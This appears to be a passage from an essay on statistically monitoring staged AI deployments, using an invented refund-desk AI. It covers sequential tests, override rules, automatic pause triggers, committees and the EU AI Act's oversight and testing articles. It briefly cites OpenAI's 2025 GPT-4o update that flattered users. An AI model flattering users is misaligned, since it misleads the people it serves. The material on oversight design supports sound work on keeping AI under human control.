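If the rate of serious mistakes is p, the probability of a particular sequence with 12 mistakes in 400 requests is p¹² × (1 − p)³⁸⁸. This is the same whether the shop planned 400 requests, stopped at the twelfth mistake or ran out of money. Bayes' rule uses only how this probability varies with p, so every stopping rule leads to the same conclusion. The data are 79.7 times as probable at 2% as at 1%, the same number as in the betting test. If the shop considered the two rates equally likely beforehand, it now gives 2% a probability of 98.8%.

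The usual reply is that an organisation also needs to know how often its procedure will give a wrong answer. Suppose the shop starts with no opinion about the AI's effect, which a Bayesian might represent with a flat prior, and declares a difference once it is 97.5% sure of the direction. This is the same threshold as the ordinary 5% test. If the AI makes no difference, the shop will still declare one 14% of the time if it checks the data five times, and is certain to declare one eventually if it keeps checking without limit.

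A Bayesian can answer that an effect of exactly zero is implausible, and that anyone who disagrees should give zero some prior probability. That is a fair answer for someone making up her own mind, but it helps less when the developer chooses the prior and a regulator has to trust the result. E20 applies its principles to both Bayesian and conventional methods. Anscombe's condition is also hard to meet at a desk where operators can override the AI, because fair reporting includes the outcomes of all the cases the AI did not finish.

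### Changing the AI's share of cases

A staged deployment changes the assignment probabilities by design. This can create an effect out of nothing. In the following invented example, the AI and staff are equally good, but January's returns are harder than February's:

| | AI requests | Staff requests | Harm rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| February | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
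| Pooled harm rate | 11.7% | 16.4% | |

Pooling the months makes the AI look almost five points better, because most of its requests came in the easier month. E20 describes the same danger in trials that shift patients towards whichever treatment is doing better.

The shop can avoid the problem by comparing the groups within each month and then averaging the differences, which are both zero here. It can also weight each request by one divided by its probability of landing in its group. Each AI request then counts ten times in January and twice in February, and both groups have a harm rate of 15%. Both methods require a log of the probability in force when each request arrived. Neither can use a period when everyone or no one gets the AI, because there is no comparison group.

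### Changing the question or the outcome

No statistical method can correct for a shop choosing its estimand because of the result. From the refund desk's first log, the shop could report a reduction in harm of 0.8 points across all requests assigned to the AI, or 1.0 point across those where staff let it act. Both are legitimate estimates, but a shop that chooses which to emphasize after seeing them will tend to choose the larger.

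E20 allows researchers to select an estimand during a trial if they defined every candidate beforehand. The shop might list two populations, all requests and refunds under €20, and choose one to continue with at the halfway point. Testing each at the 2.5% level would keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%. The shop should still expect its estimate for the chosen population to be somewhat too favorable, since it probably picked the one with luckier results so far.

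Some changes to an outcome measure are harmless. If the complaints system changes its categories in March, someone who has not seen the results by group can write a new definition and apply it to all requests from both groups since January. But an analyst who notices an unexpected difference in the results should treat it as a hypothesis and test it on later requests.

### When the AI changes during the trial

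AI systems rarely stay the same for long. Suppose the first version reduces harm by two points and handles 3,000 requests, then an updated version increases harm by two points and handles 1,000. The average effect is a one-point reduction in harm. This is accurate for those 4,000 requests but a poor predictor of future effects, because the version now in use increases harm.

The obvious fix is to record the version for every request and compare each version with the staff requests from the same period. But a desk with 5,000 requests a week, split evenly, would need almost six weeks to collect 14,000 in each group. If the developer updates the AI every two weeks, the shop won't finish testing any version before the next one replaces it. The shop may not know about the updates unless its contract requires the developer to announce them.

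The shop can instead define the treatment as the AI together with the way its developer maintains it. Trella and colleagues did something close to this in the toothbrushing trial, where the algorithm kept learning but the rules for updating it stayed fixed. The shop's result would then apply to future versions only if the developer keeps updating the AI in the same way. It probably wouldn't apply after a move to an entirely new model.

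Anytime-valid tests can handle updates if the shop's claim covers every version. In the example with serious mistakes, the claim could be that no version makes them at a rate above 1%. If that is true, the bets are never better than fair, whichever version is running, so an E of 20 is evidence that at least one version exceeded 1%.

However, a long good record can delay the alarm. After 1,000 requests with 10 mistakes, E has fallen to about 0.04. If a bad update then raises the mistake rate to 4%, E takes roughly 350 more requests to reach 20, compared with about 180 if it had restarted from 1. The shop should therefore also start a new test at each update, and divide its 5% among those tests if it wants one guarantee for the whole rollout.

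#### Approving changes before they happen

US regulation of medical devices has a formal way to limit such changes. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

In its guidance on AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan in which the manufacturer describes the specific modifications it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For instance, a company might plan to use scans from new types of machine to retrain a tool that reads chest X-rays, and to release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of test images. The plan would not cover turning the tool into one that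 recommends treatment.

Such a plan would partly address Michelle Mello's concern about Utah's prescription pilot, which was that companies could substantially change an accepted tool without fresh scrutiny. It does not replace an experiment, because a test on stored images leaves out the doctors who use the tool. But experimenters can learn from the plan which versions to expect, which makes it more reasonable to study those versions as one treatment.

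### Does a fixed design make learning too slow?

The main objection to strict preregistration, in which researchers publish a binding plan before they start, is that it makes learning from a deployment too slow. Suppose that two weeks into an eight-week trial, an engineer finds a fix that would prevent one harm per hundred requests. If the AI handles 5,000 requests a week, holding the fix back for the remaining six weeks would allow 300 avoidable harms. Luo and colleagues applied such fixes without waiting for their cooling trial to end, but they then could not tell why the savings grew.

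The shop can release the fix at once, close the old version's test with the data it has, and register a new test for the new version. Its results for the old version will be less precise, but it no longer plans to use that version.

Paperwork is a separate burden. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies think E20 requires more justification for adaptive designs than for fixed ones. Independent committees and simulation studies may be justified for a drug that millions of people will take, but they would be excessive for most refund desks. A dated page stating the estimand, the outcome measures, the test and how overridden cases will be handled would prevent the worst errors described here, and takes perhaps an afternoon to write.

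Commenters on E20 also asked EMA to explicitly recognize platform trials, which add and drop treatments under one continuing protocol. This design would suit AI well, since a new version could enter the trial each month while the staff comparison group continued.

The objection is strongest for harms that nobody thought to measure. A plan for OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have named user ratings as the main outcome, and following it strictly would have meant waiting for more ratings while the model flattered people. No plan should stop an operator from acting on such a harm. The operator can withdraw the system first, then add the harm to the outcomes measured in the next stage.

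## Must the override rules be fixed in advance?

Only some of the override rules must be fixed in advance. Before a stage begins, an operator should decide which results will force the stage to stop and how the analyst will treat overridden cases, because people who settle these points later can pick the answer they like. But the right to overrule the AI in a single case protects people best if staff can use it for any reason, including one that nobody thought of beforehand.

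### When the log explains every override

Fixed rules could help an analyst estimate how the AI would do alone, which the refund desk's first log could only place within a range of 20 percentage points. Let R = 1 if staff override one of the AI's requests and R = 0 if they leave it. Let X be everything the log records about the request before that decision, and let Y(1) again be the outcome if the AI handles the request to the end. The analyst needs the following condition:

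P(R = 1 | X, Y(1)) = P(R = 1 | X)

Ignorability is the statistical condition that, among requests that look the same in the log, staff are no more likely to override the ones the AI would have got wrong. If it holds, the requests the AI finished can stand in for overridden requests with the same X.

Suppose the draw gives the AI 10,000 requests, and the log marks 2,000 of the customers as angry. The AI would cause harm in 4% of the calm requests and 20% of the angry ones, or 7.2% overall. A rule sends 10% of calm requests and 80% of angry ones to staff, chosen at random. The AI then finishes 7,200 calm requests with 288 harms and 400 angry ones with 80 harms. Its raw harm rate is only 4.8%, because most of the angry customers have gone. The analyst can correct this by giving the two kinds of request their original weights:

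0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%

A rule that sent every angry customer to staff, with no random choice, would also satisfy the condition, since X alone would decide each override. But the AI would finish no requests from angry customers, so the analyst would have no similar completed requests to use in place of the overridden ones. She therefore also needs P(R = 0 | X) to be above zero for every kind of request. The strictest override rules, which leave nothing to chance, do not meet this second condition.

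### When staff know more than the log

Suppose that half of the angry customers have a tangled order, perhaps with two parcels and an earlier partial refund, and that the log doesn't record this. The AI would cause harm in 30% of the tangled requests and 10% of the other angry ones. Staff recognise the tangled orders and take over all 1,000 of them, plus 600 of the other angry requests and the same 800 calm ones as before.

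The log shows the same number of overrides of each recorded kind, but the AI now finishes 400 fairly easy angry requests with 40 harms. The adjustment gives 5.2% instead of 7.2%. If staff themselves cause harm in 5% of calm requests, 20% of tangled ones and 10% of the other angry ones, the results compare as follows:

| Harm rate | Rule chooses at random | Staff pick out the tangled orders |
|---|---|---|
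| Staff group, without the AI | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| AI group as assigned, overrides included | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Adjusted estimate for the AI alone | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| True rate for the AI alone | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The intention-to-treat comparison, between the first two rows, is correct in both columns. It doesn't depend on why staff stepped in, because the draw formed the groups before anyone had a reason to step in. The comparison measures the effect of the AI as this desk operates it.

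The adjusted estimate in the second column is wrong, and the log contains nothing that would reveal the error. A manager who relied on the estimate would expect abolishing overrides to reduce harm from 6.3% to 5.2%, but harm would rise to 7.2%. Yet the knowledge that made the estimate wrong also let operators prevent 20 harms. A shop that allowed only rule-based overrides would estimate the AI's performance more accurately but handle refunds worse.

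### Holding managers to a number

Fixing the rules in advance also limits bias in decisions about a whole stage, because the manager who can pause the rollout often has a stake in it. Without fixed rules, a manager who dislikes the AI can keep checking the results until a bad week occurs by chance, and then pause the rollout. A manager who wants the AI to succeed can blame each bad week on the courier or the time of year.

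A trigger set in advance restrains both kinds of manager, and the shop can calculate beforehand how often it will go off. Suppose the shop accepts serious mistakes in 1% of requests and decides to pause the stage if any block of 500 requests contains 12 or more such mistakes. An AI that just meets this standard has about a 5% chance of being paused needlessly over ten blocks. If the true rate is 3%, each block has about an 82% chance of setting off the trigger.

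An outsider can also check whether the shop obeyed the rule, because the log records when the twelfth mistake was discovered and when the AI stopped receiving requests. Nobody could check compliance with a standard as vague as the "consistent safety" in Utah's prescription pilot.

### What a list leaves out

Those who favor leaving overrides to operators' discretion can point out that people rarely anticipate the worst problems. One example is the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A more careful team might have foreseen that problem, but it would still have missed others.

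Staff also know things about individual cases that no rule takes into account. Someone could add a rule for tangled orders at the refund desk once the pattern was known. But by then there may be a new problem, such as a flooded warehouse or a new kind of fraud, and an employee will probably notice it first.

A right that people can use only in listed circumstances is also weaker within those circumstances. The employee must decide whether a case qualifies before acting, and a customer's chat may end while she is reading the list. If she acts and the case doesn't qualify, she has broken a rule, so she will tend to wait when in doubt. And if she correctly sees that a refund is about to go to a stranger, but the list doesn't cover that case, the shop has forbidden her to stop the refund.

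People can misuse discretion or use it badly. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who says that too many people see human oversight as a panacea, although overseers don't always judge an AI's decisions well. The overrides by price managers at Zalando and merchants at the car parts retailer support that warning. But a firm that finds its staff's overrides unhelpful can train the staff or change what they see. It couldn't learn this under a rule that forbade the overrides.

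An operator can let people stop the AI when no rule requires it, but forbid them from keeping it running when a rule requires them to stop. This would resolve much of the disagreement. Unforeseen hazards and private knowledge are mostly reasons to allow stops that the rules don't require, while motivated reasoning does the most damage when people keep the AI running against the rules.

The separation isn't perfect, because stopping can also do harm. If the AI is safer than staff, every needless pause exposes customers to more mistakes. Stopping can also limit what researchers learn. At Glen Canyon, a series of cancellations, each defensible on its own, left them with very little evidence. An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee when a manager stops the experiment on a hunch, but it can't replace the data lost when a stage is cancelled.

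### Committees that may depart from their own rules

Drug trials combine written rules with judgement through a data monitoring committee, made up of outside experts who can see results by treatment group while the trial is running. Before the trial starts, a charter usually sets out when the committee will meet, what it will examine and which results should lead it to consider stopping. These stopping boundaries are normally guidelines, so the committee might let a trial continue past one if the drug seems to prevent heart attacks but may increase deaths, or recommend stopping because of a side effect that the charter didn't list.

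A data monitoring committee advises the trial's sponsor, who makes the final decision. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) describes the committee's primary responsibility as recommending whether to continue, modify or stop a trial. The guidance, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is still marked as a draft.

According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the FDA also advises committees to keep minutes of every meeting, with separate minutes for open and closed sessions, and may ask for them after the trial. Sponsors should also check why a committee recommends changing the trial, because the reason may be an unexpected rise in serious side effects, which sponsors have to report.

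A company could copy much of this cheaply. Only two people, both from another department, would see the comparison between the AI and staff, and they would record their advice before each stage. This would suit decisions about a rollout, but it would be too slow for single cases or for a fault that reaches thousands of customers in an afternoon, so a committee can't replace an automatic stop.

### Binding and non-binding futility boundaries

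Clinical statisticians have worked out what a trial loses when researchers are allowed to ignore one kind of stopping rule, the futility boundary. This boundary is an interim result so poor that the trial should stop because it is unlikely to succeed. Researchers must obey a binding boundary but may ignore a non-binding one.

The earlier plan has 14,000 requests in each group and allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring the AI better than staff. The shop now adds a futility boundary. It will look at the results halfway and stop if the AI leads by less than one standard error. If the AI makes no difference, the shop will stop halfway 84% of the time.

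A few of those stopped trials would have recovered by luck and ended in a false alarm. Stopping them lowers the false alarm rate from 2.5% to about 2.0%. A designer who can rely on the boundary may then make the final test easier to pass, lowering its threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 1.85, which brings the rate back up to 2.5%.

| Futility boundary | Final threshold | False alarms if the shop obeys | False alarms if the shop always continues |
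|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 1.85 | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Non-binding | 1.96 | 2.0% | 2.5% |

If the manager likes the AI and continues past a binding boundary, the lucky recoveries return and push the false alarm rate above 2.5%.

The binding version has slightly more power. If the AI really reduces harm from 10% to 9%, and the shop follows the boundary, it will detect the improvement about 76% of the time with the binding version and 74% with the non-binding one. Giving up two percentage points seems worthwhile to keep the freedom to continue. Other override rules can be handled the same way, by setting the statistical threshold as if people will ignore the rule whenever they are allowed to.

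This protects only against wrongly concluding that the AI is better. Ignoring a safety boundary leaves the false alarm rate unchanged, but that is no reason to treat the boundary as optional, because it has a different purpose.

### What European law fixes and what it leaves open

The European Union's AI Act also combines fixed rules with discretion. It places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that ranks job applicants and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A refund desk would probably fall outside this group.

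#### Oversight in ordinary use

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires a high-risk system to be supplied to the organisation that uses it in a form that lets overseers decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

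Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets overseers decide case by case when to override a system. It does not list the situations that justify an override or ask overseers to record their reasons. Its one fixed rule is that two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before an organisation acts on it, although the law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

An experiment that randomly blocks some overrides, as Zalando's did, is hard to reconcile with a right to override in any particular situation. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" may leave some room for such experiments, but a careful company would probably prefer to send a random share of overrides to a colleague for a second opinion, so that a person still makes each decision. For high-risk systems, the law may rule out the most direct way to learn what would have happened without an override.

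#### Testing before release

Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk systems that are not yet on the market. Approval requires a written plan. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, a vendor's summary, the national authority must approve both the test and the plan, but 30 days without a response counts as approval unless national law requires an express decision.

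The article also protects overrides. One condition, according to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (*Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*), is that people can have the AI's outputs "effectively reversed and disregarded". Participants may also withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Some departures from the plan may therefore have no recorded reason, so an analyst can't count on ignorability. She can still compare the groups as assigned if she is allowed to keep tracking the outcomes of people who withdraw.

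According to the copy of Article 76 on Better Regulation, an authority can act if it learns of a serious incident or has other grounds to think a real-world test doesn't meet the conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only authorities and the Commission can see the test's registration, unless the company agrees to publish it. A plan fixed in advance restrains a company much less if its customers and rivals can't read it.

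The same text requires the provider of a high-risk system on the market to investigate an incident without delay. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the AI in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful because engineers who fix a fault at once may otherwise destroy the evidence of how it arose.

#### After the 2026 amendments

An amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, left the wording of Article 14 alone. But the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows changes around it:

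- Article 60 used to cover only the high-risk uses that the Act lists. It now also covers AI in many regulated products.
- A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for a second group of products, which includes vehicles, aircraft and now machinery. It carries over most of the conditions in Article 60, but not the one about reversing outputs. Perhaps this is because nobody can reverse an emergency stop that a car has already made.
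- By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that certain duties of the Act, potentially including Article 14, can be limited.

The duty to provide oversight starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

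The testing rules, including Article 60, came into effect more than a year before the oversight rules for ordinary use will. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives the same date for the extended testing rules. Until the oversight rules apply, some companies may see little reason to seek approval for a test.

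Article 60 leaves the detailed elements of a testing plan for the Commission to specify. The Commission could require each plan to state how the company will analyse overridden cases. This would add perhaps a page to each plan and make the test results much easier to interpret.

### A layered arrangement

An operator could combine these ideas in four parts, here applied to the refund desk:

- The shop pauses the stage automatically if any block of 500 requests contains 12 serious mistakes. The manager can't cancel the pause, and someone outside her team must approve the restart.
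- Staff may override any request for any reason. They record the reason immediately after acting, with the other details in the log described earlier.
- Before the stage starts, the shop writes down how it will analyse both. The main result is the difference between the groups as assigned, and any estimate for the AI alone comes with its assumptions and the range it would have without them.
- The shop changes triggers, override rules and definitions only between stages. Anyone with the right to stop the AI can still do so at any time.

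The automatic pause responds to changes in the overall error rate, such as a tripling of wrong refusals, that an employee who sees one wrong refusal can't detect. Individual overrides let employees stop a particular mistake, such as a refund about to go to a stranger, which nobody could predict from a count of mistakes.

Overrides and the trigger also interfere with each other. If the AI gets worse but staff take over the dangerous requests in time, the mistakes never happen and the trigger doesn't fire. The shop could add a second trigger, such as staff overriding more than 30% of a block. This should lead to a review rather than a pause, because overrides can also rise when a new employee is cautious or customers bring harder cases.

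Nobody has shown that this proposal works better than simpler arrangements. The cooling trial by Luo and colleagues was fairly similar, combining automatic hand-backs with an unrestricted right to remove the AI. But without a count of how often each was used, readers can't tell how the two safeguards affected the results.

### How the arrangement could fail

#### Reasons written afterwards

An employee who waits until the end of the day to record why she overrode the system already knows that the customer has complained, and may remember being more worried than she was. The shop can reduce this distortion by storing the time of each entry and preventing later edits. Even a reason recorded right away may be poor, since busy people tend to click the first item on a list.

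A more basic difficulty is that staff write reasons only for the requests they override. To use a reason in the adjustment, the analyst must know which other requests it applied to. For "flooded warehouse", she can look up every order from that warehouse, but she has no similar way to check "something felt wrong". A reason such as "customer was confused" is harder to check than the flood, but it can be done. The shop could have someone read a random sample of all the AI's chats, each up to the same point, and mark the confused customers without knowing which chats staff took over.

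Recorded reasons are therefore more useful for finding faults in the AI than for estimating how it would perform without overrides. The shop shouldn't assume ignorability just because every row has a recorded reason.

#### Triggers that are too loose

The people who set a trigger may be the ones who want the rollout to succeed. Suppose they choose 20 serious mistakes per block instead of 12, which still sounds strict. If the true rate is 3%, the trigger goes off in only about one block in eight. On average, about 120 serious mistakes happen before the pause, compared with about 18 under a trigger of 12.

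Both versions look equally firm in writing, so the shop should publish the calculation along with the number. Someone outside the team can then ask how badly the AI would have to perform before the trigger was likely to fire. A trigger can also be too sensitive. If it stops the desk every other week for no reason, managers will demand an exemption and may well get one.

#### Staff who stop overriding

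Logging may discourage overrides, especially if staff think managers will use the log to judge them. In the example with tangled orders, staff cause harm in 20% of these orders and the AI in 30%. If the log deters staff from taking over 200 of the 1,000 tangled orders, 20 more customers will suffer harm. That would cancel the benefit of letting staff choose which requests to take over.

The shop can let staff act first and explain later with a click or two, and can promise to use their reasons only to study the AI. That promise conflicts with another purpose of the log, which is to hold people responsible. A manager who finds that one employee overrides half of her requests will want to talk to her, and the other employees will hear about it.

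The deterrent effect is at least easy to measure. The shop could randomly choose half of its employees to give a reason for each override, while the rest only press the button. Detecting a fall in the override rate from 20% to 17% would take about 2,600 AI requests in each group, and more to allow for differences between employees. A busy desk could collect these in a few weeks. A much larger trial would be needed to find out whether the missing overrides would have prevented any harm.
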